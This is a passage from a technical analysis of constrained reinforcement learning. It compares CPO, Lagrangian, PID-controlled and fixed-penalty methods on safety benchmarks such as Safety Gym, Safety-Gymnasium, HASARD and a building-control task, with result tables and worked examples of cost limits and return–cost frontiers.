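Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on the circle-running task (Circle) and the apple-gathering task (Gather). Only a narrow part of the circle was permitted. The point robot's circle had a radius of 15, but the robot had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line. In Gather, each apple gave a reward of 10 and each bomb had a cost of 1. The robots were a point, a four-legged ant and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid with ten controls.

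CPO approximately enforced the limit in all five combinations of robot and task and was generally more consistent than the primal-dual baseline. On the two point-robot tasks, its cost followed the limit almost exactly.

But in every task except Point-Gather, CPO constrained the sum of the true cost and a small network's prediction of the chance that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 steps, or 20 steps for the ant and humanoid. Since the prediction is never negative, a policy that keeps the sum within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, so the prediction adds a safety margin. It also provides a warning before the robot reaches an unsafe state. The main cost curves for these tasks show the sum, not the true cost.

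In a separate comparison of true cost, the prediction network almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without the network, CPO was still "nearly constraint-satisfying".

CPO also needed some tuning. One setting, between 0 and 1, controls how much the cost estimates rely on costs recorded later in the episode instead of on a critic's predictions. At 1, CPO greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient for the more complex robots and took unsafe steps. Overestimating this gradient is dangerous once the robot is over the limit, because CPO then corrects too little. For example, if it estimates that slowing down reduces cost twice as fast as it really does, it slows down only half as much as it should. Achiam and colleagues settled on 0.5 for the ant and humanoid, and 0.92 worked nearly as well. They present CPO as a way to avoid choosing a learning rate for λ, which is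 fair, but the designer still has to get settings like this one right.

### The Safety Gym results

In 2019, Ray and colleagues ran CPO on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, alongside PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, and unconstrained PPO and TRPO. They used a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds per environment. The table gives averages at the end of training, relative to unconstrained PPO. "Violation" is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the limit.

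| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO's average excess was 59% of that of an agent that received no cost information, while the Lagrangian methods' was about 2 or 3%. This reversed the 2017 ranking. A rival's carelessness can't explain the reversal, because Joshua Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and a joint first author of the benchmark. In his dissertation, Achiam writes that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and prompted the move to PID-Lagrangian methods.

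However, the Lagrangian methods achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return when complying with the constraints. The averages also combine results from three very different robots. Each entry below gives return first and violation second.

| Algorithm | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.436, 0.975 | 1.158, 0.909 | 0.688, 1.513 |
| CPO | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.552, 1.065 |
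| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.000, 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565, 0.014 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.054, 0.019 |

On Doggo, the Lagrangian agents stayed within the limit but got almost no return. Ray and colleagues conclude that these algorithms struggle to learn safe walking, even though unconstrained learning can control the same robot well. The Doggo environments, a third of the total, are therefore weak evidence about whether a Lagrangian method can do a task safely. The Point results are better evidence, because TRPO-Lagrangian kept more than half of PPO's return on that robot with hardly any violation.

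CPO builds on TRPO, so unconstrained TRPO is a fairer comparison than PPO, whose violation on Doggo was slightly smaller than CPO's. Relative to TRPO, CPO removed about 30% of the excess on Doggo and 60% or more on Point and Car, but this was not enough to meet the limits.

Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best. They didn't test a fixed penalty, although they argue against fixed penalties and cite the 2017 comparison with CPO. The experiment therefore ranks CPO against adaptive penalties but doesn't show whether a good constant λ would have done as well as either.

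### Which explanation fits?

Ray and colleagues attribute the failure to approximation errors in CPO. Achiam's dissertation concludes that these errors must come from a mismatch between the surrogate cost and the true cost, because the surrogate was correctly constrained.

Ji and colleagues suggest instead that CPO missed its limits because it relies on Taylor approximations and on inverting a very large matrix, which can occasionally produce bad updates. Such errors would affect the step that CPO proposes, and the line search is meant to catch them. If the surrogate stayed within the limit, the line search did catch them, and the remaining explanation is error in the surrogate itself. That error could come from the changed mix of situations that a new policy encounters, from small samples or from an inaccurate critic.

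Random error alone would scatter costs on both sides of the limit of 25. CPO's average excess was more than half as large as PPO's, so its errors must have been mostly in the same direction. One likely source is how CPO chooses each step. Among steps with an acceptable predicted cost, it picks the one with the highest predicted return, which favours risky steps whose cost it happens to underestimate.

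CPO also cannot correct for a repeated prediction error. In the speed-and-steering example, suppose that the true cost after every update is 8 higher than predicted. CPO then settles at a cost of 33. At each update it measures an excess of 8, computes a λ of 0.8 and a step that should remove the excess, and ends up at 33 again. A Lagrangian method with equally poor predictions would keep raising λ as long as the measured cost stayed above 25. This is the advantage of integral control over proportional control, and it would explain how Lagrangian methods met the limit in Safety Gym despite their own approximations.

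The second explanation is that Safety Gym is harder than the 2017 tasks. Ray and colleagues infer this from CPO's failure, which would be circular if there were no other evidence. But the set-ups do differ in ways that should make cost harder to estimate. Safety Gym has random layouts and several kinds of obstacle, and in most cases CPO had far fewer episodes per update there:

| Task | Steps per episode | Limit | Episodes per batch |
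|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Gather (2017) | 15 | 0.1 | About 3,300 |
| Point-Circle (2017) | 50–65 | 5 | About 770–1,000 |
| Ant-Circle (2017) | 500 | 10 | 200 |
| Ant-Gather (2017) | 500 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Humanoid-Circle (2017) | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Doggo, Safety Gym | 1,000 | 25 | 60 |
| Point and Car, Safety Gym | 1,000 | 25 | 30 |

In the 2017 experiments, CPO came closest to its limits on the two tasks with the most episodes per batch. Those tasks also used the simplest robots, so this is weak evidence that more episodes helped. CPO also approximately met its limit on Humanoid-Circle, even though that task had only 50 episodes per batch, about as many as Doggo.

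It is also unclear whether obstacle density explains the violations. CPO's violation relative to PPO was lower on the crowded level 2 environments (0.428) than on level 1 (0.757). But PPO incurs much higher costs on level 2, so CPO may still have exceeded its limits by more there in absolute terms.

A third possible cause is that Ray and colleagues left out the prediction network. This can't fully explain the missed limits, because CPO followed the limit almost exactly on Point-Gather without the network and nearly met the limits elsewhere in the 2017 comparison. The omission could still matter more in Safety Gym, where the errors the network had compensated for were probably larger. Ray and colleagues didn't run CPO with the network, so their results can't separate the effect of leaving it out from the effect of the tasks' difficulty.

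A designer could also create a margin by giving CPO a stricter limit. In the example with a constant error of 8, a nominal limit of 17 would produce a true cost of 25. This works only if the designer knows the error and it stays the same throughout training.

### Does the ranking survive other people's code?

A programming mistake could have caused CPO's poor result in 2019. Ji and colleagues checked their own library, SafePO, against OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents and an independent library, RL-Safety-Algorithms. The table shows final cost as a multiple of the limit of 25, from at least three seeds. Each cell lists the results for SafePO, Safety Starter Agents and RL-Safety-Algorithms, in that order.

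| Level 1 task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Button, Car | 1.75, 3.65, 3.30 | 1.08, 0.78, 0.63 |
| Goal, Car | 1.63, 2.49, 1.25 | 1.09, 1.04, 0.91 |
| Button, Point | 1.61, 3.01, 3.25 | 1.29, 0.92, 0.87 |
| Goal, Point | 1.10, 1.99, 2.05 | 0.91, 0.94, 0.72 |

CPO exceeded the limit in all 12 cases, while TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in four, by at most 29%. A bug in one library is therefore unlikely to explain CPO's failure on these tasks.

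How badly CPO failed depends on the implementation. On the Button task with Point, OpenAI's version earned 70% of PPO's return at three times the cost limit, while SafePO's earned 12% at 1.6 times the limit. The independent version did worst, earning 3% of PPO's return at more than three times the limit. FOCOPS, a related algorithm, varied even more. On the Button task with Car, its cost was 1.2 times the limit in SafePO and six times the limit in the original authors' code, which also earned much more reward. Because versions of the same algorithm differ this much, small differences between algorithms in a single library mean little.

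The ranking also changes with the type of task. In the velocity tasks, CPO met the limit in 14 of 18 combinations of task and library, compared with 12 of 18 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Cost in these tasks depends directly on the robot's current speed, and there are no random obstacles, which should make the surrogate more accurate. The 2017 Circle tasks were similar because the forbidden zone never moved, so CPO's early success is compatible with its later failure.

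Velocity tasks can still be hard for CPO. Ji and colleagues also tested seven velocity tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. A multi-agent version of CPO exceeded the limit on four, while multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian met it on all seven.

Their larger comparison covers 20 navigation tasks, only in SafePO. The Lagrangian methods look less dependable there than they did in 2019. The last two columns show the published results averaged over the 20 tasks, with any cost below the limit counted as zero excess.

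| Algorithm | Tasks over the limit | Average excess, as a share of the limit | Average return, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12 of 20 | 57% | 0.67 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 of 20 | 35% | 0.64 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 of 20 | 23% | 0.36 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit equally often, but CPO exceeded it by more and earned about the same return. PPO-Lagrangian was the safest of the three and again earned the least. The PID version of PPO exceeded the limit on 11 tasks.

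CPO did worst on the Doggo robot in 2019, but in this comparison it met the limit on three of the four Doggo tasks. These included Goal and Push, where it earned 30% and 46% of PPO's return.

These libraries still differ in details unrelated to constraints. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removed more of those differences by building every method on the same TRPO code, with the same networks and training procedure. Its 72 test set-ups include drones, robot arms and walking robots. CPO and a close relative tended to keep rewards near those of unconstrained TRPO but gave up safety on complex robots. Lagrangian-type methods were the safest group overall but earned much less reward on those robots. Zhao and colleagues note that both patterns match the 2019 results.

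Their test set the target cost to zero, which is stricter than a limit of 25, and none of the CPO or Lagrangian methods reliably achieved it. The comparison therefore shows which way each method errs, but not whether it can settle at an ordinary limit. A related method, projection-based CPO (PCPO), first takes a step to increase reward and then moves the policy back towards the permitted set. Compared with plain CPO, it made the drone much safer, but in many other cases it made the policy slightly less safe.

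### A trust region that narrows near the limit

A more direct remedy is to change how CPO approaches the limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, blame its oscillation and overshoot on noisy cost estimates and on the fact that the constraint affects an update only when the policy is already close to the limit. Their algorithm, C-TRPO, makes cost part of the distance that defines the trust region. If m is the remaining margin, $d - J_C$, and a is the predicted increase in cost, the distance in their experiments is

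$$D_{KL} + \beta\Big[(m-a)\ln\frac{m-a}{m} + a\Big],$$

and it is infinite for any step predicted to exceed the limit. For small a, the term in brackets is about $a^2/(2m)$. The same increase in cost therefore uses up 15 times as much of the allowed distance when the margin is 1 as when it is 15.

In the speed-and-steering example with β = 1, using this small-step approximation, the two methods approach the limit very differently:

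| Cost before | Predicted cost after CPO | Predicted cost after C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 11.6 |
| 20 | 25 | 20.6 |
| 24 | 25 | 24.1 |

C-TRPO mostly improves steering, which adds no cost, and raises speed only a little, so at a cost of 10, return rises by 3.3 instead of 5. As β approaches zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

If the policy does exceed the limit, C-TRPO ignores reward and reduces cost, as CPO's recovery step does. But it resumes the task only once cost is below 80% of the limit, or 20 in this example. This stops the agent from staying so close to the limit that a small error would put it over again.

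Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method, with infinitely small steps and exact estimates, stays in the safe set if it starts there and converges to the best safe return. The modified distance affects how training reaches the best policy but, unlike a log-barrier penalty on reward, does not change which policy is best. Real training uses larger steps and inexact estimates, and Milosevic and colleagues do not analyse the effect of limited samples.

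One experiment compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four on navigation and four on speed limits, with five seeds and ten million steps each. In the combined results, C-TRPO's return was competitive with the best methods and its final cost was below the limit, while CPO's final cost was above it. TRPO-Lagrangian also finished below the limit, but its summed excess cost during training was notably higher than C-TRPO's. P3O, the exact-penalty method, had a lower summed excess cost than C-TRPO, but its cost stayed far below the limit and its return was lower.

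These averages use only the middle half of the runs, which makes the comparison less sensitive to luck but leaves out the most dangerous quarter. In further tests, the modified trust region and the 80% rule both appeared to reduce violations, so the trust region's geometry explains only part of the improvement.

C-TRPO still depends on the same kind of cost estimates as CPO. Milosevic and colleagues found that its performance was closely tied to the accuracy of these estimates, and that return began to fall when β was above 1, partly because the added cost term is noisier than the KL divergence. The method makes errors less harmful by approaching the limit slowly and backing away after a violation, but like CPO it has no running total that would correct an error repeated at every update.

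## Do adaptive penalties beat a well-tuned fixed one?

The 2019 Safety Gym experiments did not include fixed penalties, and most searches for a good coefficient tried only a few values. A fair comparison requires finding the best fixed λ for a task, then comparing it with methods that adjust λ during training. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did this on four tasks in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In March 2026 they extended the study to eight tasks and retitled it *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

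### A sweep of 25 multipliers

Four of the eight tasks are level 1 navigation tasks for the Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium (Circle, Goal, Button and Push). The other four are speed-limit tasks with the Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant bodies. On each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten random seeds each. They then drew a smoothed curve of final cost against λ and found the value where it crossed the cost limit, which they call λ*.

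Each task had two limits, the usual 25 and either 10 for navigation or 400 for the speed-limit tasks, which makes 16 pairs of task and limit. For each pair, they compared ten runs at λ* with ten runs of the ordinary Lagrangian method, which they call gradient ascent, and ten runs of a PID-controlled multiplier. The sweep took 2,000 runs and the comparison another 480.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty is a Lagrangian method with the step size for the multiplier λ set to zero. The three methods can therefore use the same learning algorithm and differ only in how they update λ.

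| Task | λ* at a limit of 25 | λ* at the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 (limit 10) |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 (limit 10) |
| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 (limit 10) |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 (limit 10) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 (limit 400) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 (limit 400) |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 (limit 400) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 (limit 400) |

The best fixed penalty varies about sixfold between tasks with the same limit of 25, and more than a hundredfold across the whole table. Hopper's value of 0.07 is below the swept range, so it presumably comes from extending the smoothed curve.

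These numbers vary even though the 2026 version uses the gradient rescaling of Stooke and colleagues, which should in theory put λ* close to 1. At a limit of 25, λ* is fairly close to 1 on the four speed-limit tasks, but not on Goal and Button. A plausible reason is that the algorithm estimates the lengths of both gradients from samples, so the scaling factor partly reflects noise.

### Return–cost frontiers

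The sweep also gives each task's return–cost frontier, which is the best return available at each cost. The frontier is the upper edge of the points when we plot every policy's return against its cost. Its slope is the return a designer gives up by lowering the cost limit by one unit.

Suppose the best return at cost $C$ is $2\sqrt{C}$. A cost limit of 100 then allows a return of 20, a limit of 25 allows 10, and a limit of 10 allows 6.3. Lowering the limit by 15 reduces the return by 3.7 if the limit starts at 25, but by only 1.6 if it starts at 100, because the curve is steeper at low cost.

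The slope at each point is also the fixed penalty that selects it, because a robot stops taking on more cost once an extra unit adds less than λ to its reward. In this example, the slope is 0.2 at a cost of 25. A designer who sets λ to 0.19 misses that target slightly, with a cost of 27.7.

The effect of a small error in λ depends on how much the frontier bends. On a straight frontier, such as the one in the two-policy example, the slope is the same everywhere, and a slight change in λ moves the robot from one end to the other. In the first version of their study, Spoor and colleagues found an almost linear relationship between return and cost on the four navigation tasks. They couldn't tell whether the benchmark's definitions of reward and cost caused this. Whatever the cause, a fixed penalty then needs a very accurate λ.

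How strict a benchmark limit is also depends on the frontier. Speed-limit episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a limit of 400 lets the robot break the speed limit on 40% of the steps in a full-length episode. Hopper's λ* of 0.07 suggests that this limit hardly restrains it. At a limit of 25, Hopper needs a λ of 1.11. A given limit, such as 25, is therefore strict on one task and mild on another, and a ranking of methods at one limit may not hold at another.

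### What the final policies cost

On the Goal task with a cost limit of 10, the final cost averaged 8.49 with the fixed λ* and 9.06 with gradient updates, both under the limit. With PID control it averaged 27.47, nearly three times the limit.

Across the 16 pairs, the results were:

| Method | Mean cost above the limit | Best return among methods that met the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ* | 7 of 16 | 2 |
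| Gradient updates | 4 of 16 | 7 |
| PID updates | 7 of 16 | 6 |

No method met the limit on the remaining pair.

The seven misses for the fixed multiplier are weaker evidence against it than they appear. Spoor and colleagues chose λ* so that the cost would land exactly on the limit. Even if they had succeeded perfectly, noise between seeds would have put the measured mean above the limit about half the time, so seven or fewer misses out of 16 would be unsurprising. Four or fewer would happen about 4% of the time, which is weak evidence that gradient updates end slightly below the limit.

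This also complicates the return column, because a policy with a mean cost of 25.1 is excluded from the comparison while one with 24.9 can win it. The fixed multiplier was tuned to land at the cost limit and was excluded seven times, but it won only two of the nine comparisons in which it remained. Gradient updates won seven of their twelve, and PID updates won six of their nine. Chance violations near the limit therefore don't fully explain the fixed multiplier's poor record.

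A designer could have avoided some of the constraint violations by choosing a slightly larger λ, which would have lowered return a little. That would make a fixed penalty safer but wouldn't help it achieve a higher return than an adaptive one.

The first version of the study adds some support for adaptive penalties. It didn't rescale the gradients, so its fixed λ was a true constant penalty. Gradient updates of λ matched the best fixed value on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push, although training on Push hadn't fully converged. In the 2026 version, the constant λ is multiplied by a scaling factor that can change as the agent learns. This makes the fixed penalty partly adaptive, and a true constant penalty might do better or worse.

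The training curves suggest why changing λ might lead to a better policy than holding it at the right value throughout. Agents trained with gradient updates to λ first pursued reward and then cut their cost, while agents with a fixed λ* improved more gradually and behaved more cautiously from the start. An agent that learns the task before the penalty grows may discover skills that an agent penalised from the beginning never tries. Spoor and colleagues leave open whether this advantage is general.

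### A weak test of PID control

PID's seven misses are weak evidence about PID control in general, because the study used a single setting for all tasks, with $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$ and no derivative term. The 2020 experiments that favoured PID used proportional gains of 0.1 or more.

With such small gains, the multiplier barely moves. An agent that is 50 over the limit adds 0.005 to λ per update through the integral term and another 0.005, temporarily, through the proportional term. Training lasted 35 million steps, or about 1,750 updates. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, λ started at 1 and needed to reach about 4.67. The integral term could supply the difference only after the summed error reached

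$$\frac{4.67 - 1}{0.0001} = 36{,}700,$$

which is an average excess of 21 at every update of the run. The final cost of 27.47 was still 17 above the limit, which fits a controller that ran out of time. On Button at the same limit, λ couldn't get to 7.95 unless the agent averaged 40 over the limit throughout training.

The proportional term also provides almost no damping at this size. In the two-policy example, these gains would leave each swing about 97% as high as the one before. Spoor and colleagues report that PID-controlled multipliers move more smoothly than gradient-updated ones, but this is more likely because they change slowly than because they are damped. The first version lists a step size of 0.035 for the gradient method, 350 times the PID controller's integral gain.

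Their conclusion that PID isn't a plug-and-play method still holds, because a designer who copied these gains from one task to the next would have met some limits and badly missed others.

### What the sweep leaves out

The fixed multiplier in the final comparison was tuned with 250 training runs on each task, ten seeds for each of 25 values. In practice, tuning would take less computation, because a designer wouldn't need ten seeds for every value and could use one sweep for many different limits. But even one seed per value means 25 runs, whereas gradient updates to the multiplier can produce a usable policy in one.

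Many of those trial runs would also be unsafe. On Button with a limit of 10, every run with λ well below 7.95 should end above the limit, and most of the sweep is in that range. On a physical robot, those violations would count against the fixed penalty, just as violations while tuning PID gains count against the PID method.

Final costs also don't show which method violated the constraint least during learning. The fixed λ* trained cautiously early on, which suggests that it might cause fewer violations during learning even where its final return is lower, at least compared with an adaptive multiplier that starts near zero, as in the first version of the study. The 2026 version started the adaptive multipliers at 1, which should reduce their early violations on tasks where λ* is close to 1.

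The first version does give some training figures, but only for the two adaptive methods and six seeds. "Time over" is the percentage of time steps with cost above 25, counted from when the agent first met the limit.

| Task | Gradient: best return | Gradient: time over | PID: best return | PID: time over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | Never met the limit | – |
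| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control was much safer on Circle and Push, slightly worse on Button and useless on Goal. The violation count excludes the initial overshoot, which is often the worst part. It also doesn't measure the size of each violation, so an agent that stays near 26 half the time looks worse than one that occasionally reaches 200.

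Spoor and colleagues question whether violations during training should be the main target, since Lagrangian methods are only guaranteed to approach the limit eventually. They suggest saving the best policy from training and deploying it. This is sensible in a simulator, but the saved policy needs a fresh test, because picking the highest return among hundreds of policies with noisy cost estimates tends to select one whose estimated cost was low by luck.

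### A fixed penalty in a video game

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) introduces a benchmark built on the game Doom, in which agents see only the game's image. It includes a baseline, PPOCost, that subtracts cost from reward with a constant coefficient. The benchmark has six tasks with three difficulty levels, and each agent trained for 500 million steps with five seeds.

The table shows five of the level 1 tasks, with reward first and cost second. The budget is the cost limit.

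| Task | Budget | Fixed coefficient of 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden (deliver weapons without overloading) | 50 | 5.5, 3.7 | 7.5, 52.4 | 9.0, 49.8 |
| Precipice Plunge (descend a cave without falling) | 50 | 237.7, 0.7 | 147.2, 45.0 | 231.5, 43.9 |
| Remedy Rush (collect health items, avoid harmful ones) | 5 | 28.2, 6.8 | 36.4, 5.3 | 38.2, 4.9 |
| Collateral Damage (hit enemies, spare neutral units) | 5 | 68.7, 24.0 | 29.1, 5.6 | 43.3, 5.0 |
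| Detonator's Dilemma (explode barrels, spare bystanders) | 5 | 27.6, 8.5 | 21.5, 5.6 | 26.5, 5.3 |

The fixed penalty left most of the budget unused in the first two tasks and exceeded it in the other three. PID control stayed at or close to the budget in all five and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian in each. Tomilin and colleagues call it arguably the most effective method on the benchmark. It did much worse in Safety-Gymnasium, where its controller gains were tiny.

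This comparison doesn't test a well-tuned penalty, though, because the coefficient of 1 was arbitrary. The fixed penalty still beat PID in two tasks. In Precipice Plunge it earned slightly more than PID with almost no fall damage. On level 2 of Armament Burden it earned 7.6 at a cost of 6, while PID earned 5.5 at a cost of 50 and PPO with no penalty earned only 4.2. An overloaded agent slows down in that task, so penalizing overloading also leads it to deliver weapons faster. The same coefficient failed on the harder levels of Remedy Rush, where agents avoided the harmful items by collecting almost nothing. Their reward was 0.01, compared with 32.9 for PID on level 2 and 13.5 on level 3.

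Tomilin and colleagues also tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on level 1. In Remedy Rush, cost fell from 50 to 23, then 6, then almost zero, and raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 cut the reward from 18 to zero. The value that meets a budget of 5 therefore lies between 1 and 2, close to the point where the agent stops earning reward. In Precipice Plunge, cost was 399 at a coefficient of 0.5 and 2.3 at 1, so the agents either jumped or climbed down, and none came near the budget of 50. In Collateral Damage, even a coefficient of 2 left the cost at 8.6.

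We can't use this sweep to judge whether a fixed penalty beats PID. At a coefficient of 1, the reward for Armament Burden is 0.13 in the sweep but 5.5 in the main results for the same setting. Something in the set-up must differ, so only comparisons within each set of results are safe.

*CRAX*, a later benchmark from the same lead author, again compares a subtracted cost with adaptive penalties, this time in simulated robotics. It uses eight tasks, ten seeds and a sweep of each method's settings, and evaluates each finished policy over 128 episodes. None of its seven safe-learning methods was best on every task. In its test of sample sizes, uncertainty shrank quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. The five seeds in *HASARD* and the ten used by Spoor and colleagues are therefore reasonable numbers, but neither is enough to settle a difference of a few per cent.

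### When the weight is right and the agent still fails

A comparison from building control separates choosing the right objective from learning to achieve it, two problems that a sweep of λ mixes together. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, used PPO to train an agent to heat and cool simulated buildings. The agent had to limit energy costs and carbon emissions while keeping every room within a comfortable temperature range. The contest that supplied the simulator scores controllers with a weighted sum in which discomfort has a weight of 0.6.

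They first used a controller that plans with a model of the building to measure how much energy and carbon could be saved by relaxing comfort. Relaxing comfort by one unit saved about 0.15 units of energy and carbon on the contest's scale. This is the slope of the frontier, which economists call a shadow price. The fixed penalty's weight of 0.6 is about four times higher, so the best policy under that penalty should also keep people comfortable.

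PPO with that fixed weight didn't learn to do so. The Lagrangian version started from the same weight and raised it whenever discomfort was above a threshold. The table gives losses per time step in thousandths. Both total losses use the original weights, so they are comparable.

| Training steps | Fixed: total loss | Fixed: discomfort | Lagrangian: total loss | Lagrangian: discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
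| 50,000 | 92.3 | 21.9 | 93.2 | 21.3 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 | 5.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 10.1 | 37.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.6 |

Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak. All rooms share one reward per step, so one cold room hardly changes it. The multiplier amplified the signal by a factor of 19 to 30 within the first 400,000 steps. Besides finding the right exchange rate between reward and violations, an adaptive penalty can therefore keep increasing until the signal is strong enough to change the agent's behavior.

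But nobody tried a fixed weight 20 or 50 times larger, which might have had the same effect. The multiplier also never settled, reaching 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because discomfort during training fell below the threshold only when a building was almost empty. The last two rows of the table come from two runs per method. So the experiment shows that a penalty that is adequate in theory can be a poor one to learn from, but it doesn't compare the Lagrangian method with a well-tuned fixed penalty.

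A fixed weight did beat the strict constraint when comfort mattered little. Chen and colleagues rescored the planning controller's runs with lower comfort weights. Once the weight fell below the shadow price of about 0.15, tolerating some discomfort was better than enforcing the temperature range. At a weight of 0.006, a penalty beat the strict constraint by 28%.

### Off-policy agents and tighter limits

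PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from its latest policy's experience. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC and TD3 also reuse old experience, so they need fewer steps. In a preliminary test on the Circle task, Spoor and colleagues trained SAC with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. SAC's frontier had a different shape from PPO's and gave less return at the same cost. A good λ therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

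The largest recent set of off-policy results comes from Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, who used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and one to three million steps. They didn't test a fixed penalty. Their results do show how often the adaptive baselines met a limit of 25 after training:

| Method | Tasks with mean cost above 25 | Highest mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 4 of 8 | 195.3 |
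| TD3-Lagrangian | 3 of 8 | 72.9 |
| SAC with PID | 3 of 8 | 34.1 |
| TD3 with PID | 2 of 8 | 32.4 |

Several of these misses are tiny, such as 25.3 and 25.9. The 195.3 is much larger and comes from SAC-Lagrangian on the HalfCheetah task, where the standard deviation was 389.3 over 500 test episodes, 100 for each of the five trained policies. The mean and standard deviation would be almost exactly these if four policies never broke the speed limit and the fifth broke it at about 975 of every 1,000 steps. In that case, one training run in five failed outright, and the mean doesn't represent any of the five policies. PID control had no failure of that size.

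The limit matters at least as much as the update rule. Liu and colleagues also trained the four baselines with limits of 15 and 5 on four of the tasks (Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Goal with the Point robot). Of the 16 combinations of baseline and task, 6 exceeded the limit when it was the customary 25, 9 when it was 15 and 12 when it was 5. A study that reported only the results for 25 would miss most of these failures. With a limit of 5, TD3-Lagrangian averaged 390 on Hopper.

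In their own method, when the agent's cost predictor indicates that an action would break the limit, the training program also samples small changes to that action, picks one with a lower predicted cost and pulls the policy towards it. A separate multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It rises while the program keeps finding safer actions and, unlike λ, never falls.

Both versions of the method met the limit of 25 on all eight tasks. On the three navigation tasks, the SAC version's costs were between 12.6 and 14.4, and on two of those tasks it earned less reward than either SAC baseline. Liu and colleagues count lower cost as better at every level, so this caution counts in the method's favor in their comparison. But about half of the permitted cost went unused on the navigation tasks, which is a waste if staying further below the limit adds no safety.

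Similar caution applies to *SteinGate* (2026), which reports that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit for long periods in Safety-Gymnasium. In both cases, the researchers ran the Lagrangian methods as baselines for a new method of their own, which they had more reason to tune. Spoor and colleagues had no new algorithm to promote, so their results for gradient updates are more credible than the poorer results in these two papers.

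## What if the limit is zero, or every episode counts?

The comparisons so far use a policy's average cost, which can hide rare disasters. Limiting the average does limit how often they can happen. Because cost is never negative, if the mean is 25, at most 5% of episodes can have a cost of 500 or more, and at most 2.5% can be unsafe at every one of their 1,000 steps. That guarantee is too weak for a robot that works next to people.

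### Averages, tails, episodes and states

A designer who worries about the worst episodes can restrict them directly. One option is a limit on tail cost, such as the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. A stricter option is to require every episode to stay within the limit. These three imaginary policies have the same mean cost:

| Policy | Episode costs | Mean | Mean of worst 5% | Highest | Cost-free episodes |
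|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 25 every time | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0% |
| Uneven | 20 in 80%, 45 in 20% | 25 | 45 | 45 | 0% |
| Rare disasters | 0 in 95%, 500 in 5% | 25 | 500 | 500 | 95% |

All three policies meet a limit of 25 on the mean, but only the steady policy also meets it on its worst 5% of episodes, or on every episode. If even one unsafe step is a catastrophe, however, the policy with rare disasters is the best, because the others have at least one unsafe step in every episode.

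A limit can also apply at every state the agent visits. It isn't enough to restrict the immediate cost of each action, because a car that is speeding towards a wall incurs no cost until it is too late to brake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, therefore restrict the predicted future cost:

$$Q_C(s_t, a_t) \le \delta \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

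Here $Q_C$ is the expected sum of future costs after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, and δ is 0.1. A collision that is certain to happen 200 steps ahead contributes $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, which is above δ, so the car breaks the rule long before it reaches the wall. The rule still allows some risk. A robot with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of an unsafe step has a $Q_C$ of about 0.1, and it averages one unsafe step per 1,000-step episode.

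A limit of zero has the same effect whether it applies to the mean, the tail or each episode, because the mean can be zero only if every episode has zero cost.

### A budget for every episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce a positive limit on every episode by giving the agent a budget. Like Jiang and colleagues, they let the agent observe its running cost, here as the amount of budget that remains, z. While the budget lasts, the agent receives its normal reward, and once it has overspent, it receives −n at every later step:

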